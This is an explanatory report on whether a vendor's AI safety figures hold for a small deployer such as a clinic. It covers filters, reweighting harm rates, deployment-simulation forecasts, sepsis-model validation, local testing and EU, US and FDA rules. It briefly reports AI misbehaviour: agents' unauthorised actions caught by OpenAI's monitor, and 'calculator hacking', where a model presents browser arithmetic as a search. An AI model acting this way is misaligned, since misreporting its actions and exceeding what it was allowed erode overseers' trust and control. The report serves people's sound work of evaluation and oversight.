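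Monitoring an agent for its own misbehaviour is a separate job from catching abusive users. OpenAI monitors all external use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools, which it says takes significant compute. If the monitor finds a possible unauthorised action in ChatGPT or Codex, it may prompt the user to review the action. On other routes, such as the API, the task stops. A deployer that runs an agent on its own computers would need its own monitor and would have to decide how to handle alerts at night.

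### Filters a small deployer can run itself

A small deployer can replace some of the missing filters. OpenAI offers a moderation service that keeps no record of the text it checks, although the clinic would have to send patients' messages over the internet. AWS sells filters called Guardrails that work with any model, including other companies' models, and advertises that they block "up to 88%" of harmful content.

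The 88 per cent is a best-case marketing figure and doesn't refer to OpenAI's biology test. As a rough illustration, a filter that missed 12 per cent of harmful answers would reduce a 5.7 per cent rate to about 0.7 per cent, if the filter and the model failed independently. That is more than twice the 0.3 per cent with OpenAI's monitor, but still far better than no filter.

A deployer can also download an open safety classifier and run it on its own computers, so that all messages stay there. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, for example, classifies text using a policy that the deployer writes. It comes in versions with about 20 billion and 120 billion weights, which need at least 10 and 60 gigabytes of memory at 4 bits per weight. Smaller guard models need less memory but are still slow on an ordinary processor.

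OpenAI describes the safety reasoner behind GPT-5.6 as similar to its open model, gpt-oss-safeguard. A deployer can't use the reasoner's published recall as an estimate for the open model, because OpenAI trained the reasoner specially and measured it together with the subject classifiers. The deployer would need to test the open model separately, using the deployer's own policy.

A small deployer can copy the two-step design to save time. Suppose the clinic's assistant sends 1,000 replies a night, and a guard model takes five seconds to check each one. Checking them all would take about 83 minutes of computing. If a fast classifier flagged only 50 replies for the guard to check, the guard would need about four minutes. But the guard can't catch harmful replies that the classifier doesn't flag. If each step caught 95 per cent of the harmful replies that reached it, the two together would catch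 only about 90 per cent (0.95²).

False alarms may be a bigger problem than paying for the computer. Suppose two of the 1,000 replies are harmful, and the filter catches 88 per cent of harmful replies but also flags 2 per cent of harmless ones. On an average night it would raise about 20 false alarms and fewer than two real ones. If staff had to read every flagged reply, they would soon learn to expect a false alarm. If the filter blocked the replies automatically, about 20 patients a night would get no answer. Any report of how much a filter catches should therefore also give how often it flags harmless text.

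A general filter may also screen for the wrong kind of harm. Many guard models look for topics such as violence, weapons and sexual content, so a polite reply that tells a patient to double a dose could easily pass. The clinic would need a classifier that applies the clinic's own written rule, such as "flag any reply that tells a patient to change a dose".

The clinic can use the 300 clean replies from the flagship's test to estimate how often such a classifier raises a false alarm, but not how many bad replies it catches, because none of the 300 are bad. To measure that, the clinic would need to write some bad replies, ideally with a doctor's help, and include indirect ones such as "most people take two of these". If the classifier caught all of 100 varied examples, the clinic could be fairly confident that it misses fewer than 3 per cent of replies like them (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

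## Do results from the vendor's own users hold for a small deployer?

A vendor's rate of harmful replies depends on what its users ask as well as on the model. A clinic could run the flagship with every filter in place and still see ten times the vendor's rate, because more of its requests are the kind the model handles badly. The vendor's figures are still useful if the vendor reports them by type of request and the clinic knows what share of its own requests is of each type.

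### How the mix of requests changes the harm rate

The overall harm rate is a weighted average:

harm rate = Σ (share of requests of each type × harm rate within that type)

Suppose a model gives a harmful reply to 0.01 per cent of routine requests and to 1 per cent of requests from people in distress. People in distress send one in 100 of the requests from the vendor's users, and one in five of those from patients at a clinic that deploys the model.

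| Type of request | Vendor's users | Clinic's patients |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 99% × 0.01% = 0.0099% | 80% × 0.01% = 0.008% |
| Distress | 1% × 1% = 0.01% | 20% × 1% = 0.2% |
| Overall harm rate | about 0.02% | about 0.21% |

If the clinic's assistant sends 1,000 replies a night, the vendor's figure implies one harmful reply every five nights, but the clinic would get about two a night from the same model.

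A different mix of requests can also reverse a comparison between two models. Suppose an update halves the harm rate for routine requests, to 0.005 per cent, but raises the rate for requests involving distress to 1.2 per cent. The vendor's overall rate falls from 0.020 to 0.017 per cent, while the clinic's rises from 0.21 to 0.24 per cent. The vendor could truthfully call the new model safer, even though installing it would increase harm at the clinic.

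When a vendor gives only its overall rate of harmful replies and the share of each type, the clinic can still work out a worst case. Distress is 20 times as common among its patients as among the vendor's users, and routine requests are slightly less common, so the clinic's rate can't be more than 20 times the vendor's, or about 0.4 per cent. It would reach that limit if all of the vendor's harmful replies had gone to people in distress.

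### When the vendor's figures still apply

These calculations hold only if the harm rate within each type of request is the same for the vendor's users and the deployer's, and the deployer's users make no type of request that the vendor never measured.

Statisticians have studied the same problem in medical trials. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, imagine a trial in Los Angeles that measures a treatment's effect in each age group. Doctors in New York, where people are older on average, want to know the effect there. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, they can use this formula:

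P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z)

Here y is the outcome, do(x) means that the researchers assigned the treatment, and z is the age group. P stands for probabilities in Los Angeles and P\* for those in New York. The doctors take the effect at each age from the trial and weight it by New York's age mix. Replacing age groups with request types gives the harm-rate formula above.

The formula can fail if z is only a stand-in for the factor that affects how people respond. In a second example, Pearl and Bareinboim replace age with language skill, which doesn't influence the treatment but varies with age. New Yorkers at a given skill level may be much older or younger than people at that level in Los Angeles, so they may respond differently. In that case, the effect measured at each skill level doesn't carry over.

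Even within one category, such as "questions about medicines", a small deployer's rate of harmful replies can differ from the vendor's. Suppose the model gives harmful replies to these questions 0.1 per cent of the time in short conversations and 1 per cent of the time in long ones. If 5 per cent of the vendor's conversations about medicines are long, the vendor's overall rate is about 0.15 per cent. If half of a clinic's are long, the clinic's rate is 0.55 per cent. A deployer should therefore sort requests by whatever makes the model fail, which might be the length of the conversation, the language or signs of distress.

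The model can also change the mix of requests. If a cheap model gives vague answers, patients may send more follow-up questions, and a count of last year's messages will understate how many long conversations to expect. Pearl and Bareinboim show that when the treatment (here, the model) affects z (the request type), the weights have to come from the target population under that treatment. The clinic would therefore need to count request types again during a trial of the new assistant.

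The second condition fails if, for example, patients send photographs of rashes and the vendor tested only text. The clinic then has no harm rate for those messages, and leaving them out of the sum would treat their risk as zero.

Usage statistics alone can't establish that the conditions hold, because different causes can produce the same statistics but require different formulas. The deployer also needs either some understanding of why the model fails or a local test. If the deployer buys a leaner version, the vendor's rates within each type may not apply either, because the vendor measured them on a different model.

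### What replayed conversations can forecast

Before releasing a new model, OpenAI forecasts its harm rates with deployment simulation, which replays past conversations through the model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested the method with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, then compared the forecasts with the rates in real conversations after release.

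OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, that means a forecast of 15 or about 7. The largest miss for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

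For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports median errors of 1.2 times for disallowed content and 1.5 times for misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT. To get these figures, the company replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations through GPT-5.5 and compared the results with that model's known rates. A small error shows that the replay is realistic, but not that the forecast would hold for other users.

Changes in what people asked caused less error than flaws in the replay. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfectly realistic replay, their largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is reassuring for a vendor that releases successive ChatGPT models, but less so for the clinic, because ChatGPT's users in March probably resemble its users the previous autumn far more than they resemble a clinic's patients.

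The study also left out the traffic most like the clinic's. Williams and colleagues excluded API conversations, the enterprise version of ChatGPT, Codex coding sessions, and conversations with files attached. They warn that their forecasts apply only to the mix of conversations they sampled.

OpenAI is cautious about applying results from its own employees to its customers. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, it replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI said the results were mainly a signal about risk inside the company and not a direct measure of safety outside it, because customers use the models differently. It gave the same warning about GPT-5.6 in July. The clinic has at least as much reason to be careful with results from ChatGPT's users.

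Experiments with WildChat give some idea of how much accuracy falls when the users change. WildChat is a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users got free access to older OpenAI models in return for sharing their chats. When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations through GPT-5-series models, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations.

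Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, ran a similar comparison and found that 95 per cent of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents as for the other kinds. Other people's conversations can give a rough idea of how a chatbot will behave, but they are of very little use for predicting how an agent will behave. Forecasts may be less accurate for the clinic, even for a chatbot, because WildChat and ChatGPT both have general users.

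### What the clinic can take from a forecast

The clinic can learn more from a forecast's separate categories than from its average. OpenAI expected GPT-5.6 Sol to produce about as much disallowed content as GPT-5.5 overall. But it forecast that disallowed replies about mental health would fall by roughly 40 per cent, from 0.03 to 0.02 per cent of replies, and that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40 per cent, from 0.05 to 0.07 per cent. A clinic with many distressed patients would probably see fewer disallowed replies, while a dating app might see more.

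| Vendor's result | What a deployer with different users can do with it |
|---|---|
| List of misbehaviours found | Use it to decide what to test |
| Change in one category between two models | Treat it as a reasonable guess for similar requests |
| Overall harm rate | Adjust it for the local mix, if the vendor gives a rate for each type of request |
| Harm rate for agents | Test again with the tools and tasks the agent will have |
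| No cases found of a very rare harm | Don't assume the harm is absent |

The last row matters because OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A harm too rare to measure among ChatGPT's users could be much more common among people who are ill.

To adjust an overall rate, the clinic needs to know how often the model fails on each type of request. OpenAI's headline figures are shares of all replies. For example, its forecast for harassment covers replies on every subject, including recipes and homework. A vendor could also report the number of requests of each type and the harm rate for each.

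### What happened when hospitals checked a vendor's figures

Hospitals have more experience than most deployers in checking a vendor's claims on their own patients. The best-known case is the Epic Sepsis Model, which estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model from Epic, a vendor of electronic health records.

In a study published in 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the model at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system. According to NHLBI, a US government research institute, sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the 38,455 hospital stays they examined. The model missed 67 per cent of the sepsis cases, even though it sent alerts for 18 per cent of all stays.

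Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* gives the model's AUC as 63 per cent in Michigan, compared with 76 to 83 per cent on Epic's fact sheet. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

The gap may come partly from how failures were counted, not only from different patients. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researchers considered imprecise. The Michigan team also excluded alerts that came after a clinician had acted. A deployer has to check what the vendor counted as a failure before comparing rates. "Harmful advice" could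 be as hard to define consistently as sepsis.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). They set the alert threshold separately at each site so that the model caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

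| Result | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, per cent | 82 | 85 | 90 | 92 |
| Score needed to catch 60 per cent of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Visits without sepsis that set off an alert, per cent | 17 | 12 | 6 | 4 |
| Alerts that were correct, per cent | 13 | 26 | 25 | 20 |

This time the vendor's figure for ranking patients held up well. Epic had reported an AUC of 83 to 86 per cent at three sites, and the four outside systems were near or above that range. The alert threshold did not carry over from one system to another. With Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60 per cent of its sepsis cases. Emory would have had many more alerts with Michigan's threshold of 14.

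The third row shows the first condition failing. Among visits without sepsis, the false-alarm rate was four times as high in Michigan as at MetroHealth, so adjusting for the share of patients with sepsis would not have been enough to predict one site's results from the other's. Each site had also tuned the model on its own past patients, which may explain some of the differences in scores. A chatbot's failure rates have more ways to vary between sites, because it answers almost anything, while a sepsis model does one narrow job with structured medical records.

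### Which hospitals test for themselves

Most American hospitals that use predictive AI now test at least some of it. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 82 per cent tested models for accuracy in 2024, 74 per cent tested for bias, and 79 per cent monitored or evaluated models after introducing them. Fewer did so for all or most of their models: 71 per cent for accuracy, 57 per cent for bias, and 58 per cent for later monitoring or evaluation. The hospitals reported these figures themselves, and the figures don't measure how good the tests were.

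A study of 2023 data from 2,425 hospitals gave lower figures. According to the University of Minnesota's summary, 61 per cent of hospitals tested their models for accuracy and 44 per cent for bias. Chang and colleagues found similar shares, 63 and 44 per cent, for hospitals that had tested all or most of their models that year, so the two analyses probably counted different things.

Both analyses found less testing at hospitals with fewer resources. Chang and colleagues found that small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to report local tests. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, hospitals were also more likely to test tools they had built themselves than tools that came with their records software. So the hospitals that rely most on a vendor's evidence are often the least likely to check it.

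A small hospital may also have too few cases to test a model, even if it has the money and expertise. If a model catches about 60 per cent of sepsis cases, a hospital needs about 370 patients with sepsis to measure that rate with a margin of error of 5 percentage points. In the 2026 study, 3.3 per cent of visits involved sepsis. At that rate, the hospital would need records from about 11,000 visits. A large hospital could collect those in a few months, but a rural one with 25 beds might need years.

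### What a small deployer can afford to test

A chatbot is easier to test than a sepsis model in one respect. The clinic doesn't have to wait for patients to fall ill, because it can send the assistant old messages and have a nurse check the replies. If the nurse finds no failures in n replies, the highest failure rate that fits the result at 95 per cent confidence comes from this equation:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

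| Replies checked, no failures | Upper limit on failure rate | Nurse's time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 300 | 1% | 5 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 17 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 500 hours |

Almost any clinic can check 300 replies. One failure raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 1.6 per cent, and two raise it to 2.1 per cent. If the clinic then changes its prompt to fix the failures, it needs new messages for the next test, because it fitted the new prompt to the old ones.

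The clinic can get more from 300 replies by choosing messages where it has least reason to trust the vendor's figures. With a random sample, about 60 would come from people in distress, and a clean result would limit the failure rate for distress only to about 5 per cent. If all 300 came from people in distress, a clean result would limit it to 1 per cent. Suppose the vendor had measured the clinic's exact model and found a harm rate of 0.01 per cent on routine requests, and the clinic had good reason to expect the same. The clinic could then combine the two results:

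80% × 0.01% + 20% × 1% ≈ 0.21%

The clinic could say with 95 per cent confidence that its overall rate was no higher than about 0.21 per cent. It would need about 1,400 clean replies from a random sample to show the same thing. It would have to sort about 1,500 old messages to find 300 from people in distress, but sorting a message is much quicker than checking a medical reply. The sorting would also measure the clinic's mix of requests to within about 2 percentage points.

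One test isn't enough, because patients' questions change with the seasons and with events such as a flu outbreak. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more during the life of a single ChatGPT model than between releases, although updates to the system prompt may explain part of this. If a staff member read ten random replies each night, the clinic would have a fresh sample of 300 every month.

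Small deployers could also share the work. In the 2026 sepsis study, each health system analysed its own records using a common method, and Wong and colleagues combined only the results, so no patient data left any site. A group of clinics could do the same with one set of grading rules and one trained tester, who would visit each clinic or work on its computers. The clinics could also share invented test messages, because these contain no private information.

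If ten clinics each checked 300 replies and found no failures, they could jointly conclude that their average failure rate was below about 0.1 per cent. Each clinic could still only conclude that its own rate was below 1 per cent, unless it could show that its patients were similar to the others'.

Neither a single clinic nor a small group can test for very rare harms in this way. To show that fatal errors occur in fewer than one in 100,000 replies, a clinic would need about 300,000 replies without a fatal error, which would take ten months at 1,000 replies a night. It has to limit the damage from such errors by other means, such as having a pharmacist approve every dose change.

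## What do regulators accept in place of fresh tests?

European regulators let an AI vendor skip some safety work on a new model if it can show the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed. California requires no particular tests, but makes developers of the largest models publish what testing they did. American medical-device law has accepted comparison with an earlier product since 1976, so it has the longest record of how such comparisons succeed and fail. The AI rules concern catastrophic risks such as weapons and large cyberattacks, so they offer little help to a clinic that wants to know whether its AI assistant gives safe advice about medicines.

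### The EU rule on "similarly safe or safer" models

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable models on the market. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers can show that they meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed is adequate for this purpose (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Meta (Campos, 2025, *The EU Code of Practice*).

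Independent experts wrote the code's safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces as *Safety & Security Chapter*. Signatories must assess at least four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, large cyberattacks, and manipulation of large numbers of people. Before releasing a model, they carry out a full assessment, decide whether each risk is acceptable, and send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

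Several duties become lighter if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a **safe reference model**. A vendor can use a model as a reference if the vendor has completed the full assessment for it, found the risk acceptable and sent the report to the AI Office. A model that was on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025 can also be a reference, even without that assessment. Either way, the vendor must know enough about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards, and must have no other reason to think the model's risks are unacceptable. Under the code, a vendor is presumed to know enough about its own models.

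The vendor then compares the new model with the reference, separately for each risk.

| What the vendor compares | What the new model has to satisfy |
|---|---|
| Risk scenarios | The vendor foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen |
| Benchmarks | Scores are no higher, within a negligible margin of error, on general ability and on skills relevant to the risk |
| Design, behaviour and safeguards | The vendor knows of no difference that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk |

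The benchmarks can be "light-weight", but they must be up to date. The vendor may ignore a small rise in ability if it doesn't materially increase the risk. The vendor must also leave a safety margin for measurement errors and gaps in its knowledge.

A model that passes gets these exemptions:

| Duty | Usual rule | Similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation before release | Required, unless the vendor searches and finds nobody qualified | Not required |
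| Free access for outside evaluators after release | Required | Not required |
| Updated Model Report every six months | Required for the vendor's most capable models, with some exceptions | Not required if the model passes for every identified risk |
| Public summary of the Model Report | Required if needed to assess or reduce the risk | Not required |
| Public summary of the vendor's safety framework | Required if needed to assess or reduce the risk | Not required if all the vendor's models pass |

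The vendor still has to identify the model's risks, run the benchmarks, maintain safeguards and report serious incidents. It also has to justify the comparison in its Model Report, so the AI Office can see the reasoning even when it isn't public.

Campos, who founded the risk-management organisation SaferAI, illustrates the rule with Anthropic's three model tiers. If the company demonstrates that Opus, the largest, is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet and Haiku, it will have "very few specific things to do" for the smaller two. The written exemptions are narrower than that, though the rule may work that way in practice. Under a separate provision of the code, vendors need not duplicate assessments that are still appropriate, and much of the saving would depend on how generously a vendor interprets that provision.

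A reference model can also lose its status, for instance if new evidence shows its risks are unacceptable. The vendor then has six months to either find another reference for the models that relied on the old one or complete the work it skipped.

### Applying the rule to a small sibling and a distilled model

Suppose a vendor has fully assessed its flagship for two of the four risks. Without safeguards, the flagship could help people carry out serious cyberattacks, but the vendor judged the risk acceptable because of its filters and account bans. It also found the flagship too weak at manipulation to be dangerous, even without filters. The vendor now wants to sell two smaller models.

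| | Flagship | Small sibling | Distilled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | 82 | 71 | 69 |
| Hacking skills | 64 | 48 | 47 |
| Manipulation skills | 40 | 41 | 36 |
| Filters and account bans | Yes | Yes | No |
| How customers get it | Vendor's servers | Vendor's servers | Download |

The smaller model probably passes for both risks. It scores one point higher than the flagship on manipulation, but the vendor could argue that the difference is measurement error or too small to matter. If it also behaves like the flagship under attack, the vendor can release it without outside evaluators or a public summary.

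The distilled model scores lower than the flagship on every benchmark, but the vendor still has to assess its cyberattack risk in full. The flagship's risk was acceptable only because of safeguards that the distilled model lacks. Making the model downloadable also creates new scenarios, because an attacker could fine-tune it in private and nobody could ban the attacker's account.

The distilled model might still pass the assessment for manipulation, since the flagship's result didn't depend on filters. The vendor would need to consider whether fine-tuning could raise the distilled model's ability above the level the vendor tested.

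The Commission's guidelines, reproduced in PPC Land (2025), treat whatever a provider does to a model after its main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. They mention distillation and quantisation as techniques that make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. A vendor's own 4-bit copy of its flagship is therefore a version of the flagship and doesn't need a separate Model Report.

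A vendor still can't remove the filters and keep the old report, because the code requires the report to describe each version on sale, including differences in safeguards and risks. If a deliberate change materially undermines the reasons for calling the risk acceptable, the vendor has to reassess the model and update the report before selling the changed version. For comparisons between models, the code also treats each version as a separate model.

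Many small models fall outside these rules. Engineers often estimate training operations as 6 × weights × training tokens. A model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens would need about 7 × 10²³ operations, roughly a fourteenth of the 10²⁵ threshold. The provider of such a model does not have to give the AI Office a safety assessment unless the Commission designates the model as a systemic risk or it counts as a version of a larger one. The clinic's back-office model is probably exempt too.

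### The case for the rule

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) bases the code on proportionality, the principle that scrutiny should match the risk, and says the burden should not be excessive for what it achieves. It calls the reference model a "safe originator model". *EU AI Act*, a response from Hugging Face, which hosts many open models, welcomed the attempt to avoid duplicated work on derived models.

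Evaluators' time is scarce. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. If a vendor released three models and had a separate team test each model for each of the four risks, the work would take 240 team-days. Testing only the flagship this way would take 80, and the teams could use the time saved to test it more thoroughly.

The regulator is short of staff too. The drafters recommended that the AI Office's safety unit grow to 100 people. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36 people shortly before enforcement began. A unit of that size could easily spend its time reading reports on minor releases and miss a problem in a major one.

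### Objections to the rule

One objection is that outsiders cannot check the comparison. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that the code's limited publication duties significantly reduce public scrutiny. Under the rule, a buyer of the smaller model may see neither an outside evaluation nor a summary of the vendor's own. The published record of OpenAI's cheapest models has the same gaps, and a signatory could leave them in place and still comply.

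Vendors also have wide discretion. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that vendors' biological evaluations are hard to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that decisions such as when to stop testing shape a model's safety, yet vendors don't have to disclose them as decisions. The rule adds several more such judgements, including what counts as a "negligible" error or a "minor" increase.

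Project DISCO, a technology-industry policy site, criticised the third draft for a persistent lack of clarity and mentioned the draft's new terms for derived models in that discussion. The final text replaced those terms but still gives no numerical threshold for a material increase in risk.

The rule's most serious weakness is that it requires benchmarks for what a model can do but not for how it behaves. For behaviour, the vendor only has to be unaware of any difference that could foreseeably raise the risk, so a vendor that never ran jailbreak tests would have no results to explain. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, attacks on severe biological subjects succeeded far more often against GPT-6 Luna than against the flagship, Astra. Because OpenAI published those figures, it could hardly say that it knew of no difference, and would have to argue that Luna's other safeguards or lower ability made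 up for it.

The required safety margin should discourage vendors from relying on ignorance, but the code doesn't specify how wide it must be. Adding a standard jailbreak test to the benchmarks would close much of the gap at little cost.

### When does someone who modifies a model become its provider?

The rules are different when someone other than the vendor changes the model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider of the changed model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third as much computing as the original model's training.

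| What the modifier can find out | Threshold for becoming the provider |
|---|---|
| The original model's training computing | One third of it |
| Only that the original is a systemic-risk model | One third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations |
| Only that the original is another general-purpose model | One third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²² operations |

The test applies only to developers other than the model's original provider. In *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick interprets the guidelines to mean that an original provider's later work on its model never creates a new model, however much computing it uses.

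Few modifiers use anywhere near a third of the compute that went into training the original model. When someone further trains all of a model's weights, compute rises in proportion to the number of training tokens, so the threshold for a model originally trained on 15 trillion tokens is about 5 trillion.

- A clinic that fine-tunes the model on 10 million tokens of appointment letters uses one 500,000th of the threshold.
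- An outsider who trains it on a million answers from a stronger model, each 5,000 tokens long, uses about a thousandth, not counting the computing that produced the answers.
- Somebody who quantises it with 128 passages of sample text uses far less than either.

None of these people would normally become the model's provider, so none would owe the AI Office a safety assessment. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the threshold. It describes the threshold as mainly forward-looking and says its approach may change.

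A modifier who does cross the threshold has to document the change and the training data used for it, but not the whole model. The code is meant to limit modifiers' duties in this way. But under the guidelines, a modified version of a systemic-risk model is presumed to be a systemic-risk model too, so the modifier has to notify the Commission and take on the full safety duties.

The amount of computing a modifier uses is a reasonable guide to how much ability they could add, but a poor one to how much safety they could remove. Compressing a small model takes minutes, and some 4-bit copies stop refusing most of the requests that the original refused. The guidelines' one-third test is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat such a copy as a significant change in systemic risk, though a person who uploads a compressed model is unlikely to expect this.

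The original vendor keeps some responsibility. The code requires safeguards robust enough for the way the vendor releases the model, and gives fine-tuning attacks as an example of what they should withstand. A vendor that publishes weights therefore has to expect people to change them, but doesn't have to test every copy they make.

Small deployers that build a product on someone else's model may still have duties for it. The AI Act regulates AI systems separately from the models inside them, with stricter rules for high-risk uses. A clinic that has barely changed the model's weights could come under the stricter rules because of what its assistant does for patients.

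### What EU regulators can enforce in December 2026

The duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and order corrections. It can also restrict a model's sale and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

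The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models got additional questions about their safety duties, and says the office now expects providers to have their documentation ready. A vendor that calls a cheap model "similarly safe" may therefore have to produce its reasoning on request.

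Recent amendments have mostly affected other parts of the AI Act. An amending law called the AI Omnibus postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to Gao (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products now start on 2 August 2028. A clinic whose assistant counts as high-risk therefore has longer to prepare, but will also wait longer for the evidence the rules would require from its supplier.

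Gao also describes a new channel for businesses that build on a general-purpose model to complain about its provider, for example if the technical documentation is inadequate. This could help a small deployer that can't get a clear answer from a vendor about which tests it ran on a cheaper model.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. It has no equivalent of the EU's "similarly safe" rule because it doesn't require outside evaluation, so it has nothing to exempt a cheaper model from.

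The law defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The total includes any later fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer. Every frontier developer's report must cover basics such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments, give the results and state how far outside evaluators were involved. They also have to publish a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a modification is substantial enough to need a new report.

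A vendor could therefore treat a compressed copy of its flagship as a minor modification and publish nothing new, as long as that fits its own published criteria. SB 53 doesn't mention distillation. A small distilled model would usually fall outside the law because its own training takes far fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Outsiders who fine-tune or compress a frontier model generally aren't covered either, since the law applies only to developers who used that much computing themselves.

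New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter about distillation. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's computing cost more than $5 million. That would have included some small commercial models, but not a student model that a university trains in a few hours.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Many summaries describe the bill as it first passed, so a vendor would need to check the amended definitions to know whether the distillation clause still applies.

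Buyers can learn more under California's approach than under the EU's. If a vendor reuses a result from its flagship for a cheaper model, the EU may let it explain this only to the regulator. California requires a large developer to tell the public what it assessed if the cheaper model is big enough to count as a frontier model. Neither law would require the vendor to publish how often the cheaper model gives unsafe medical advice.

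### What medical devices show about comparison with earlier products

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most moderate-risk medical devices through a process called 510(k), which often requires no clinical trials. The manufacturer has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, known as the predicate. Both devices must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the manufacturer also has to show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and that the difference raises no new kinds of safety question.

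Congress created the system in 1976 and allowed devices already on sale to serve as predicates, although the FDA had never reviewed most of them. The EU code makes a similar allowance for AI models released before July 2025.

A cleared device can become a predicate, so comparisons can form long chains. In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip* (2013), Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced one artificial hip back through 95 devices and more than five decades. The manufacturer withdrew the hip in 2010 because too many patients needed further surgery. Small differences can add up along such a chain, as they can across a series of AI models.

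In *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices and their 510(k) predicate networks*, Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023) studied the predicate chains of AI devices that the FDA cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third of these devices descended from devices that contained no AI. In radiology, the task often changed along the chain. They found only a few recalls that might have involved the AI itself.

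The EU's rule seems designed to prevent long chains of comparisons. A reference model released since July 2025 must have completed the full assessment, and a model that skipped parts of it arguably has not. But the code doesn't explicitly forbid using a "similarly safe" model as the next reference. The AI Office could settle this by requiring every comparison to use a fully assessed model.

### What recall rates can and can't show

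Recall studies give some idea of how often cleared devices go wrong, although they measure different things.

| Study | Devices or recalls examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011) | 113 of the most serious recalls, 2005–2009 | 71 per cent involved devices cleared through 510(k) |
| Everhart and colleagues (2023) | 35,176 devices cleared through 510(k), 2003–2018 | 11.4 per cent had a recall |
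| Kadakia and colleagues (2023) | Devices with the most serious recalls, 2017–2021 | 44 per cent of those with known predicates had a predicate with such a recall |
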